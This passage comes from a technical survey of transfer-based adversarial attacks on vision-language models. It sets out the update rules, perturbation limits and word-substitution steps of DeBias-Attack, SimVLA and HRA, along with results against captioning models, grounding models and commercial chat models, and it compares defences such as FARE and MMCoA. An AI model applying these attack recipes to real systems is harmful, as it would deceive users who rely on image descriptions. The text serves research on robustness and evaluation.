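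Perturbations built on noise or the average image lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than those built on real photographs, especially in text retrieval. They kept more of their effect on CLIP-CNN. Gradients computed on real photographs also agreed more closely with the gradients of ALBEF and TCL. Yu and colleagues infer that when an input has little content, the surrogate's own tendencies determine the perturbation.

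The experiment shows that contentless inputs transfer relatively badly, but it doesn't show how strong these attacks were. Each success rate is divided by the same attack's rate on CLIP-ViT, so all three attacks score 100% there by definition. Yu and colleagues nevertheless treat that 100% as evidence that all three are effective on the surrogate. The experiment also can't show that perturbations built on real photographs contain the same bias. Testing that requires removing the suspected bias and checking whether transfer improves.

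### Subtracting the surrogate's tendency

DeBias-Attack maintains three perturbations of each image and uses SA-AET's caption subspace to compare images with captions. The limit is 8/255, with eight steps of 2/255. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Update a main perturbation $\delta_m$ with ordinary PGD on the real image.
2. Update a reference perturbation $\delta_r$ on the dataset's average image, with weak fresh noise added. An extra loss term keeps its effect on the real image different from that of $\delta_m$.
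3. Add each perturbation separately to the real image and compute the gradients $g_m$ and $g_r$. Remove from $g_m$ most of the part that points the same way as $g_r$:

$$c=\frac{\max(\langle g_m,g_r\rangle,0)}{\|g_r\|^2},\qquad d=g_m-\beta c\,g_r$$

4. Update the final perturbation $\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient at its current position:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g+d)\big)$$

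5. Choose the substitute word again, using both the clean image and the newly altered one.

$\beta$, normally 0.9, sets the strength of the correction. If $g_m$ and $g_r$ point in opposing directions, $c$ is zero and the correction has no effect. The published version also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Take an image with two pixels, with $g_m=(1,7)$ and $g_r=(3,1)$. Their inner product is 10 and $\|g_r\|^2$ is also 10, so $c=1$ and

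$$d=(1,7)-0.9\,(3,1)=(-1.7,\,6.1)$$

The inner product with the reference gradient drops from 10 to 1. Suppose $g$ equals $g_m$, which is plausible because both come from perturbed versions of the same image. Without the correction, the attacker would use the sign of $(2,14)$ and brighten both pixels. With it, the sum is $(-0.7,13.1)$, so the attacker darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one. The correction removes 90% of the inner product between $g_m$ and $g_r$, but only 45% of the inner product between the sum and $g_r$, because the sum still includes the uncorrected $g$.

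Yu and colleagues derive a condition for when this helps. If $g_\tau$ is the target's gradient, then to a first approximation and before taking signs, the correction changes the target's loss by

$$-\alpha\beta c\,\langle g_\tau,g_r\rangle$$

The correction therefore helps only if the target's gradient points against the reference gradient. A direction that affected only the surrogate would be orthogonal to $g_\tau$, so removing it would make no difference.

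Taking signs can change that. Suppose the target's gradient in the example is $(-1,3)$, at right angles to $g_r$. Both unsigned updates then raise the target's loss by the same amount. The uncorrected signed update, $(1,1)$, has an inner product of 2 with the target's gradient, while the corrected one, $(-1,1)$, has 4. Every pixel moves by the same amount regardless of its gradient's size, so an irrelevant component does harm when it determines a pixel's direction. Yu and colleagues include the sign in a separate proof, but it shows only that the correction doesn't increase the overlap with $g_r$.

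### How well the correction works

The strongest baseline in most of these tests is GLEAM, an attack from 2025 that applies global and local transformations to the image. These are Yu and colleagues' R@1 success rates on Flickr30K, with at most 8/255 per pixel and one word per caption:

| Surrogate and target | SA-AET | GLEAM | DeBias-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to TCL | 96.20 / 95.79 | 96.27 / 95.91 | 97.68 / 97.33 |
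| TCL to ALBEF | 98.73 / 98.41 | 98.17 / 98.46 | 93.43 / 94.60 |
| ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | 55.84 / 63.55 | 66.92 / 66.19 | 70.06 / 73.26 |
| CLIP-ViT to ALBEF | 36.40 / 50.63 | 51.83 / 62.23 | 61.52 / 67.21 |
| CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN | 71.33 / 74.24 | 79.25 / 80.43 | 83.01 / 84.12 |
| CLIP-CNN to TCL | 27.10 / 42.04 | 36.12 / 52.06 | 59.11 / 64.62 |

DeBias-Attack gains most when transferring from CLIP to the fused models, where earlier attacks did worst. When transferring from TCL to ALBEF, it scores about five points lower than SA-AET in text retrieval.

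Varying the strength of the correction gives the most direct evidence for it. These are text-retrieval rates with ALBEF as the surrogate:

| $\beta$ | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.26 | 56.93 | 59.26 |
| 0.5 | 92.25 | 61.10 | 64.62 |
| 0.8 | 91.30 | 66.47 | 67.13 |
| 0.9 | 91.89 | 70.06 | 70.88 |
| 1.0 | 89.46 | 63.93 | 66.92 |
| 1.5 | 88.72 | 61.60 | 64.50 |

At the chosen strength, the correction raises the rate by 13.13 points on CLIP-ViT and 11.62 on CLIP-CNN but lowers it by 1.37 on TCL. The drop on TCL would make sense if the reference gradient captures tendencies that ALBEF shares with TCL, since removing them would also remove part of what transfers. Related models may therefore share the bias, which would make "surrogate-specific" too narrow a name for it.

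The peak at $\beta = 0.9$ is suspiciously sharp. Raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 1.0 hardly changes the update but lowers the result on CLIP-ViT by 6.13 points, while going from 1.0 to 1.5 lowers it by only 2.33. The ablation doesn't report the spread over repeated runs and uses the same dataset as the main results. The correction still adds about seven to nine points on CLIP-ViT at 0.7, 0.8 or 1.0, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on the exact setting.

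On CLIP-ViT, several reference images give results far above the 56.93% obtained without the correction. The average image with weak noise gives 70.06%, uniform grey with weak noise 68.71%, and the average image without noise 65.89%. Yu and colleagues don't test an ordinary photograph of something else as the reference. If one worked equally well, the benefit wouldn't depend on removing content from the reference, which would undermine the explanation in terms of contentless images.

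They also find that the final perturbation increases the mismatch compared with the main one, which has no correction, in 99.1% of cases on TCL and 75.9% on CLIP-ViT. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the final perturbation uses an additional gradient at every step. The average increase is nearly seven times as large on TCL as on CLIP-ViT, although the correction lowers the success rate on TCL.

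Some of the headline figures need checking. The main results give DeBias-Attack 97.68% from ALBEF to TCL, but the ablations give 91.89% for what should be the same attack, which would put it below SA-AET and GLEAM. A similar discrepancy appears on MSCOCO. In a test of defences with ALBEF apparently as the surrogate, the reported changes imply undefended text-retrieval rates of 90.20% on TCL and 73.81% on CLIP-ViT, while the main results give 95.21% and 83.90%. The lower CLIP-ViT figure would put DeBias-Attack behind SA-AET, which reaches 76.81%. The defence test may have used different settings, but Yu and colleagues don't mention any.

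### How many text stages help

Lu and colleagues found that adding an image stage and a text stage to SGA improved it slightly. SimVLA does better with one text stage than with two, while DeBias-Attack updates the text eight times. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the extra round of SGA included more image optimization and was tested only from ALBEF to TCL, where the last text stage hurts SimVLA only a little. Nobody has reported what a second round does on CLIP.

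Counting text stages also hides what the attacks have in common. Each ends with one changed word per caption. The attacks differ more in which image they use to score that word:

| Attack | When the text changes | Weight of the clean image in the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | Before and after the image stage | None |
| LSSA | After the image stage | Half |
| DRA, SA-AET | Before and after the image stage | 60% |
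| DeBias-Attack | After every image step | Half |
| SimVLA | Before the image stage | All, using noisy copies |

All the later attacks use the clean image. Like SimVLA, DeBias-Attack also uses the image to choose the word's position, but only once, before the first image step. Both groups thus keep cross-modal guidance for the text. SimVLA removes only the guidance from an image that the attacker has already fitted to the surrogate.

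There is little sign that updating the text at every step helps or hurts. Without the gradient correction, DeBias-Attack reaches 56.93% in text retrieval on CLIP-ViT, close to SA-AET's 55.84%, and 93.26% on TCL, below SA-AET's 96.20%. The two attacks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the updates, and Yu and colleagues never vary the update frequency.

The two 2026 attacks haven't been tested against each other either. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, SimVLA reaches 63.31% in text retrieval and DeBias-Attack reaches 70.06%. The two papers' SA-AET baselines differ by less than a point. On CLIP-CNN, the attacks are within three points of each other. On TCL, SimVLA reaches 82.82%, below the 87.42% that Yu and colleagues report for SGA, which suggests that SimVLA's image attack is relatively weak at this limit.

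Both attacks produce an image and a caption that can be tested separately, so an easy first test would be to pair DeBias-Attack's images with SimVLA's captions, and the reverse, at the same pixel limit. This would show whether each attack's advantage comes from its images or its captions.

It would take a controlled experiment to tell whether transfer falls because the text is attacked repeatedly or because of the image used to score words. The experiment would fix the image optimizer, number of gradient steps, word position and list of substitutes. It would change the text once before the image attack, before and after it, or after every step, and score the final word against the clean image, the altered image or both. Each combination would need testing on TCL and on a CLIP model, with the gradient correction on and off. If repeated text attacks cause overfitting, more of them should lower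 transfer even when the final word is scored against the clean image. If the choice of image is the cause, SGA's last stage should stop lowering transfer once it scores words against the clean image.

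## Transfer from retrieval to captioning, grounding, entailment and chat models

A retrieval model ranks a fixed list of captions, whereas a captioning or chat model generates its own text. An image altered to make retrieval fail may still cause errors in captioning and chat models, because they also use an image encoder. BLIP's captioning decoder uses the output of a vision transformer much like ALBEF's, and the open chat model LLaVA uses an encoder from CLIP. If the pixel changes distort the encoder's output, they affect everything computed from it. The models are also often trained on overlapping collections of captioned images, so they may rely on similar visual features.

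But there are reasons to expect a weaker effect. A retrieval attack moves one summary vector per image, while a text decoder usually reads a separate vector for each patch, and those may still encode what is in the picture. Retrieval is also easier to disrupt, because a wrong caption only has to score slightly higher than the right one, whereas an attack on captioning has to make the model describe something incorrectly. And if the attacker passes on only the image, the attack loses its caption change, which accounts for most of its effect on CLIP models.

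### Captioning

Lu and colleagues made adversarial images on ALBEF with the retrieval objective and had BLIP write captions for them on MSCOCO. Their main measure is CIDEr, which compares the wording of a generated caption $c$ with that of $m$ human captions $s_1,\dots,s_m$:

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c)\propto\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),g_n(s_j)\big)$$

Here $g_n$ counts the sequences of $n$ words in a caption and gives rare ones more weight. The usual scaling allows scores above 100, so CIDEr is not a percentage. BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L also compare wording, while SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the captions mention.

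Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of test in 2026 with a larger pixel limit. They don't name the surrogate or the target, but their clean scores match those of Lu and colleagues on all five measures, so the target is almost certainly BLIP. The surrogate is probably ALBEF again.

| Images | Pixel limit | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 39.7 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 133.3 | 23.8 |
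| Co-Attack | 2/255 | 37.4 | 29.8 | 58.4 | 125.5 | 22.8 |
| SGA | 2/255 | 34.8 | 28.4 | 56.3 | 116.0 | 21.4 |
| SGA | 8/255 | 29.1 | 24.3 | 51.5 | 91.2 | 17.8 |
| DRA | 8/255 | 26.6 | 24.6 | 48.6 | 86.9 | 16.9 |
| SA-AET | 8/255 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 44.7 | 65.9 | 13.4 |
| GLEAM | 8/255 | 19.8 | 19.3 | 42.8 | 59.7 | 12.4 |
| DeBias-Attack | 8/255 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 42.8 | 56.3 | 11.9 |

At a pixel limit of 2/255, SGA lowers CIDEr by 13%, about twice as much as Co-Attack. BLIP's captions get somewhat worse but still mostly agree with the human ones. At 8/255, SGA's CIDEr reduction grows from 17.3 points to 42.1, more than half of DeBias-Attack's 77-point reduction at the same limit. Much of the apparent progress between 2023 and 2026 therefore comes from the larger pixel limit. DeBias-Attack's lead over GLEAM is 3.4 points.

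None of these scores measures how many captions contain a false statement, and neither group reports that number. The caption "A person standing outside" would score badly for a photograph of a woman serving at tennis, although it is true. SPICE comes closest to measuring content, and DeBias-Attack halves the SPICE score, which suggests that BLIP names wrong objects or leaves out important ones.

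### Grounding and entailment

In visual grounding, a model receives an image and a phrase such as "woman in the white coat" and marks the region it describes. An answer counts as correct if the area shared by the marked and annotated regions is at least half of the area they cover together. These are accuracies on the three test splits of RefCOCO+, a collection of such phrases:

| Attack | Pixel limit | Val | TestA | TestB |
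|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |
| Co-Attack | 2/255 | 54.26 | 61.80 | 43.81 |
| SGA | 2/255 | 53.55 | 61.19 | 43.71 |
| SGA | 8/255 | 50.45 | 57.71 | 41.34 |
| SA-AET | 8/255 | 46.03 | 53.13 | 37.12 |
| GLEAM | 8/255 | 45.51 | 54.34 | 36.84 |
| DeBias-Attack | 8/255 | 44.31 | 50.52 | 36.14 |

The rows at 2/255 come from Lu and colleagues, who used ALBEF as both surrogate and target, so these results measure transfer to a new task but not to a different model. SGA's image-caption pairs almost always fool ALBEF in retrieval, but its images lower the same model's grounding accuracy by only 2.5 to 4.9 points. SGA's lead over Co-Attack also shrinks to less than a point in grounding.

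The rows at 8/255 come from Yu and colleagues, whose clean accuracies are again identical. They don't say whether they also altered the phrases, which matters because changing "white" to "black" may make a different woman the right answer.

*On Success and Simplicity* transfers complete image-text pairs, with one word changed in the text and pixel changes limited to 2/255. It makes the pairs on the CLIP models and counts an attack as successful when the marked region overlaps the one for the clean pair by less than half. With pairs made on CLIP-ViT, SGA's success rate on the Val split is 54.92% and SimVLA's is 56.93%. The pixel changes alone would be unlikely to produce such high rates, since SGA's images lower ALBEF's score on this split by only about five points even when they are made on ALBEF itself. SimVLA beats the best older attack by at most 2.83 points, and it doesn't beat it on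 TestB.

The grounding rates also seem to reflect errors ALBEF makes without an attack. They are lowest on TestA and highest on TestB, the same order as its error rates on clean images in the table above (34% on TestA, 42% on Val and 54% on TestB). If the evaluation compared the marked regions with the annotations instead of the clean predictions, it would count all those errors as successful attacks. The order alone doesn't prove this, because difficult phrases may also be easier to disrupt.

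The same paper tests visual entailment on 2,000 pairs from SNLI-VE. A success is any change in the model's verdict on whether the picture supports the sentence. These are the rates in percent:

| Surrogate and target | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT to ALBEF | 32.97 | 32.70 | 33.17 | 38.97 |
| CLIP-ViT to TCL | 33.32 | 33.77 | 34.02 | 38.67 |
| CLIP-CNN to ALBEF | 32.72 | 32.52 | 32.37 | 39.07 |
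| CLIP-CNN to TCL | 33.42 | 33.72 | 33.67 | 38.12 |

The three older attacks stay within 1.7 points of each other across all models, which suggests that their different image attacks hardly matter here. SimVLA gains four to six points, probably because it uses the image to choose which word to replace. But a changed verdict can be correct, since the altered sentence may no longer describe the image. The paper doesn't report verdicts for the altered sentences with the clean images, which would show how often replacing the word is enough to change the verdict.

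### One perturbation for every image

All the attacks so far compute new pixel changes for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, learn one such pattern $\delta$ and one replacement word from a training set of $n$ image-caption pairs. Their attack is called HRA, and its image objective is

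$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f_I(v_i+\delta),f_I(v_i)\big)+\mathcal L\big(f_I(v_i+\delta),f_T(t_i)\big)\Big]$$

These are the same two terms that Co-Attack uses against CLIP, except that all the images share one $\delta$, which is limited to 12/255. At each step, the attacker combines the current gradient with the previous one and with gradients from a few trial steps ahead. The formula adds the look-ahead gradients while the pseudocode subtracts them, but their weight is only 0.1. Learning $\delta$ with two look-ahead steps takes about nine minutes, after which attacking a new image requires no optimization.

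To attack the text, the attacker masks each word in the training captions to find the influential ones, inserts these into other captions and keeps the word that shifts the meaning most. The stronger version of HRA replaces the most important word of each new caption with this word, while a weaker version replaces a word at random.

On Flickr30K, the stronger version transfers from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF with R@1 attack success rates of 40.98% in text retrieval and 70.28% in image retrieval. Changing only the image gives 20.33% and 21.23%, and changing only the word gives 22.73% and 57.95%. Most of the success in image retrieval therefore comes from changing the most important word in the search query.

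Zhang, Bai and Huang then reuse the perturbations from Flickr30K to attack grounding with ALBEF on RefCOCO+ and captioning with BLIP on MSCOCO. The table compares HRA with two earlier universal attacks, ETU, which changes only images, and C-PGC, which also changes a word. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Grounding (Val), from CLIP-ViT | Grounding (Val), from ALBEF | CIDEr, from CLIP-ViT | CIDEr, from ALBEF |
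|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.24 | 51.24 | 131.38 | 131.38 |
| ETU | 48.50 | 45.49 | 114.81 | 109.34 |
| C-PGC | 41.59 | 39.22 | 117.33 | 112.69 |
| HRA | 32.85 | 31.58 | 106.60 | 108.19 |

Their results also include a different attack abbreviated SGA, which combines gradients from several batches of images.

In grounding, C-PGC and HRA, which both change a word, do far more damage than ETU. In captioning, where BLIP receives no caption to alter, C-PGC does worse than ETU, and HRA's lead over ETU shrinks to 1.15 points with ALBEF as the surrogate. Zhang, Bai and Huang credit HRA's captioning result partly to its text attack, but that attack can't have contributed.

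HRA attributes its weaker effect on captioning to the fact that retrieval depends on the overall similarity between image and text, while captioning needs visual detail and the ability to write a sentence. A perturbation may therefore damage the features used for one task and not the other. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DeBias-Attack lowers CIDEr from 133.3 to 56.3 with a smaller pixel limit. Retrieval-based perturbations can thus disrupt captioning severely when the attacker fits them to each image. HRA's weaker result is probably due in large part to its use of one pattern for all images.

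Zhang, Bai and Huang also tested the opposite direction, from grounding to retrieval. They learned the perturbations on ALBEF with RefCOCO+ and applied them to retrieval on Flickr30K. These are R@1 success rates, with text retrieval first:

| Target | HRA, learned from retrieval | HRA, learned from grounding | ETU, learned from grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 91.76 / 92.42 | 46.51 / 66.46 | 15.95 / 28.74 |
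| TCL | 65.12 / 69.24 | 41.31 / 57.71 | 11.49 / 15.00 |
| CLIP-ViT | 40.98 / 60.02 | 28.83 / 46.81 | 10.80 / 16.49 |

HRA loses the most on ALBEF, where its text-retrieval rate falls by half. The experiment changes both the training data and the task, so either could explain the loss. ETU's low rates suggest that the replacement word again accounts for much of HRA's effect.

### Chat models asked to describe a picture

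Yu and colleagues ran the image-only test of chat models. They used ALBEF to make adversarial images from Flickr30K, apparently with their usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and asked five models to "describe this picture within 50 words". The models were BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL, which have open weights, and Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are closed.

Each description's score is its CLIP similarity to the image. An attack counts as successful if this score is below the mean for the clean images. The last column shows the number of images on which DeBias-Attack led to a lower score than SA-AET, and the number on which it led to a higher one.

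| Model | Success, SA-AET | Success, DeBias-Attack | Mean similarity, SA-AET | Mean similarity, DeBias-Attack | Lower / higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 3.70% | 10.50% | 0.3108 | 0.2973 | 603 / 252 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.90% | 30.80% | 0.3151 | 0.3017 | 634 / 354 |
| Claude 3.5 | 52.71% | 67.71% | 0.3123 | 0.2981 | 322 / 158 |
| GPT-4o | 58.70% | 67.46% | 0.3390 | 0.3299 | 576 / 347 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.36% | 62.37% | 0.3328 | 0.3264 | 549 / 420 |

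Yu and colleagues don't give their sample sizes, but the rates and counts fit 1,000 images for BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL, 480 for Claude 3.5 and more than 920 for each GPT model.

DeBias-Attack consistently lowers the similarity more than SA-AET does. It is much harder to tell how often either attack produces a wrong description. About half of any roughly symmetric set of scores falls below the mean, so the clean images would themselves count as successes about 50% of the time. DeBias-Attack's 67.46% on GPT-4o is about 17 points above that baseline, and SA-AET's 58.70% is about nine points above it.

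The success rates for BLIP-2 (10.50%) and Qwen2-VL (30.80%) make even less sense under this criterion. They would mean that attacked images are less likely than clean ones to get a description that scores below the clean mean. Unless the scores are extremely skewed, the actual threshold must differ from the one described. The clean means would resolve this and show how far each attack lowers the similarity, but Yu and colleagues don't report them.

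They also average the success rate over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, and argue that DeBias-Attack's advantage therefore doesn't depend on one threshold. But this average adds almost nothing to the mean similarity. A description with similarity $s$ in that range is below a share of about $(0.40-s)/0.20$ of the thresholds, so for a mean similarity $\bar s$ the average success rate is

$$\frac{0.40-\bar s}{0.20}$$

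For DeBias-Attack on Claude 3.5, this gives 50.95%, exactly the reported figure. For GPT-4o it gives 35.05%, and the reported figure is 35.53%.

The attack might also fool the CLIP model that does the scoring. If CLIP compared the description with the altered image, an accurate description could get a low score. Judging by the counts for BLIP-2, this doesn't seem to have happened. They add up to 855, which leaves about 145 ties if there were 1,000 images. Exact ties should be rare if CLIP used the altered images, since the two attacks produce different ones. But ties are easy to explain if BLIP-2 wrote the same caption twice and CLIP compared it with the same clean image.

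A lower similarity score only means that the description is a worse match by CLIP's measure. If many descriptions of altered images score lower than descriptions of the clean ones, the attack has probably changed what the model writes. The score can't show whether the new text is false, vague or focused on something else in the picture. A short but true description can score below a detailed one with a mistake in it, and getting the number of dogs wrong may barely affect the score. CLIP's scores are also not very precise, since CLIP often ranks the wrong image first even without an attack.

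A more direct test would be to ask questions with known answers, such as how many people are in the picture, and count how many correct answers become wrong after the attack. Yu and colleagues print some descriptions from GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL that become misleading or incomplete after the attack, but these selected examples don't give an error rate.

### Chat models asked whether a caption fits

*On Success and Simplicity* instead gives the chat model both the altered image and the altered caption and asks whether they match. The pairs come from ALBEF and Flickr30K, with limits of 2/255 and one word. There are 5,000 pairs per attack, but only the first 1,000 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The prompt tells the model to accept small differences and to answer "[mismatch]" only if a main object or key attribute is clearly missing or contradicted. Every such answer counts as a successful attack. These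 are the rates in percent:

| Model | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.70 | 50.34 | 52.28 | 68.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.60 | 51.12 | 51.38 | 70.58 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.08 | 90.14 | 90.20 | 94.12 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 69.01 | 61.48 | 62.03 | 72.76 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 68.57 | 61.58 | 61.44 | 72.43 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.92 | 18.06 | 17.96 | 34.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.44 | 22.86 | 22.66 | 49.53 |
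| GPT-5.4 | 49.70 | 32.20 | 31.50 | 56.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.03 | 19.57 | 19.24 | 45.16 |

As in the entailment test, the changed answer may be correct. One of the prompt's examples of a mismatch is a text that describes a dog when the image contains none. A model that reports a mismatch because of the replaced word has interpreted the image correctly, but the test counts its answer as a failure. SimVLA's captions are especially likely to truly mismatch the image, because SimVLA uses the image to choose which word to replace.

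The results also suggest that the difference comes from the replacement words rather than the images. DRA and SA-AET use the same rule to choose replacement words, and their rates are within two points of each other on all nine models, although SA-AET's images transfer better in retrieval. SGA's images transfer about as well as DRA's at this pixel limit, yet SGA scores twice as high on GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.5.

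The test has no clean baseline, so it is unclear why LLaVA outputs "mismatch" for at least 90% of the pairs from every attack. The attacks could be effective, or LLaVA could give this output for almost any pair. Running the original captions with the clean images would show how often each model outputs "mismatch" without an attack. Running the altered captions with the clean images would isolate the effect of changing the word. The most informative test would combine the original captions with the altered images. A person would still judge those pairs to match, so any increase in "mismatch" outputs over the clean baseline would show that the pixel changes caused errors.

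Without those runs, the lower rates for the GPT-5 models are hard to interpret. *On Success and Simplicity* attributes them to greater robustness than GPT-4.1's. They could also arise because the newer models, when instructed to accept small differences, do so more generously and therefore accept more wrong words. Within the GPT-5 series, Mini answers "mismatch" more often than the smaller Nano under every attack, as one would expect if a better model detects more of the altered words.

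The comparison between attacks is also less certain on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If the 1,000 pairs were independent, SimVLA's 4.1-point lead over SGA on GPT-5.5 would be slightly less than two standard errors. But the first 1,000 pairs may cover only about 200 photographs, with five captions each, which would increase the uncertainty.

The newest model tested is GPT-5.5, in a version dated April 23, 2026, and GPT-5.4 dates from March. Both received altered captions along with the images. The image-only success rates come from older models, BLIP-2 from 2023 and four others from 2024, so they can't show whether retrieval-based pixel changes alone would mislead a chat model released in 2026.

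## Whether adversarially trained encoders resist joint attacks

In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD against the model at every training step and updates the weights so that the model produces the correct output for the altered images. For CLIP, this usually means fine-tuning the pretrained image encoder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Most of these defences never train on altered text, although word replacement accounts for most of the attacks' effect when they transfer to CLIP.

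### Three training objectives

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed TeCoA, which trains the encoder to match altered images to the right class description. Let $t_1,\dots,t_K$ be sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog", one per class, with $t_y$ the correct one. The loss for an image $v$ is

$$C(v;t_1,\dots,t_K)=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v,t_y)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\mathrm{sim}(v,t_k)/\tau}}$$

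where $\tau$ is a constant. PGD looks for the altered image $v'$ with the highest loss, and training lowers the loss at that point:

$$\min_{f_I}\sum_{v}\ \max_{v'\in B[v,\epsilon]}C(v';t_1,\dots,t_K)$$

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with this. The loss involves only the ImageNet class names, so the encoder can distort its embeddings with respect to every other text. It also depends only on the direction of an embedding, while chat models built on CLIP use its length too. Their method, FARE, does without texts and labels. It keeps the altered image's embedding close to the one that the original encoder $f_I^0$ gave the clean image:

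$$\min_{f_I}\sum_{v}\ \max_{v'\in B[v,\epsilon]}\big\|f_I(v')-f_I^0(v)\big\|^2$$

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, added the text side. Their method, MMCoA, fine-tunes both encoders and uses BERT-Attack to replace a word in each class sentence. The loss pairs altered images with clean texts and clean images with altered texts:

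$$\tfrac12\,C(v';t_1,\dots,t_K)+\tfrac12\,C(v;t_1',\dots,t_K')$$

BERT-Attack mostly replaces the class name, because that word affects the prediction most. If "wolf" replaces "dog", MMCoA learns to match a photograph of a dog with a sentence about a wolf. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore be tolerance of false descriptions.

### What image training protects

Schlarmann and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder on ImageNet, with pixel changes limited to 2/255 or 4/255. They tested classification on 13 other datasets, then put each encoder into LLaVA and scored its MSCOCO captions with CIDEr. The direct attacks used the defended model's gradients. The transfer attacks used images crafted against OpenFlamingo, another chat model built on the original CLIP.

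| Image encoder | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, direct attack at 2/255 (%) | Accuracy, direct attack at 4/255 (%) | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, direct attack at 4/255 | CIDEr, transfer at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 3.1 | 25.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 102.5 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 115.9 |
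| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 93.5 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 108.8 |

The transferred images don't noticeably lower the defended encoders' scores. Some scores are higher than the clean ones, probably because the attacks used a sample of 500 images. Direct attacks still largely work, and lower the stronger FARE encoder's CIDEr score from 102.4 to 40.9. An attacker who expects FARE can also build images on a FARE encoder instead of the original CLIP, because Schlarmann and colleagues published their encoders.

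Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 6 to 19 points in these tests. FARE loses about 7 points less than TeCoA at the same training limit, and both methods lose about 6 points more at the larger limit than at the smaller one.

None of this helps against a replaced word. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that for any text $t$, fine-tuning changes the similarity between image and text by at most

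$$\frac{2\,\|f_I(v)-f_I^0(v)\|}{\max\big(\|f_I(v)\|,\|f_I^0(v)\|\big)}$$

Schlarmann and colleagues use this bound to show that FARE preserves CLIP's normal behaviour. But the bound also covers captions with a replaced word, and FARE does not change the text encoder, so the better FARE preserves the embeddings of clean images, the more closely it reproduces CLIP's original response to an altered caption. Schlarmann and colleagues say that their defence covers only images.

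### What happens when a word changes

Zhou and colleagues measured the image and text sides separately, using a smaller CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The attacks have full access to each model and can alter each pixel by up to 1/255 and change one word in each class sentence.

| Training | Clean | Image attack | Word attack | Both |
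|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.16 | 0.79 | 13.65 | 1.80 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.57 | 3.88 | 17.61 | 3.47 |
| TeCoA | 63.29 | 41.47 | 15.84 | 11.96 |
| MMCoA, image loss only | 53.47 | 32.64 | 13.42 | 9.93 |
| MMCoA, text loss only | 51.54 | 3.14 | 50.75 | 8.01 |
| MMCoA | 67.79 | 46.58 | 41.34 | 30.02 |

Training with the image loss alone barely changes accuracy under the word attack, which is 13.42%, compared with 13.65% for a model without any defence. The text loss alone helps equally little against altered images. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, TeCoA raises accuracy under the word attack from 37.24% to 56.96%. Training on altered images can't be the reason, because ordinary fine-tuning on clean data raises accuracy to 62.28%.

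The undefended model also does slightly better against both attacks together (1.80%) than against the image attack alone (0.79%). The two attacks are generated independently here, so they may be slightly cancelling each other out, which Co-Attack was designed to avoid.

MMCoA's advantage on ImageNet may come from memorization. ImageNet has only 1,000 class sentences, BERT-Attack generates ten candidate substitutes for a word, and training and testing both attack the same sentences. The model could learn the likely substitutes as extra names for each class. Results on other datasets are consistent with this explanation. After training on all of ImageNet, MMCoA beats TeCoA under the joint attack by 18 points on ImageNet but by only 1.4 points on average across the 14 other datasets (21.9% against 20.5%). Zhou and colleagues themselves conclude that no method clearly improves robustness to word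 attacks on unseen datasets.

Average clean accuracy on those 14 datasets falls from 63.3% for the original CLIP to 53.8% for MMCoA and 53.7% for TeCoA. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers it about as much, to 53.4%, so in this experiment the loss seems to come from specializing in ImageNet and not from the attacks used in training.

### MMCoA under Co-Attack

Zhou and colleagues also ran Co-Attack with 100 steps, ten times the usual number. They don't restate the limits, but their other classification tests use 1/255 and one word. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under Co-Attack. For the last column, they trained on 50 images per ImageNet class and tested on other datasets. The clean average covers 15 datasets, including ImageNet, and the attacked average covers 13.

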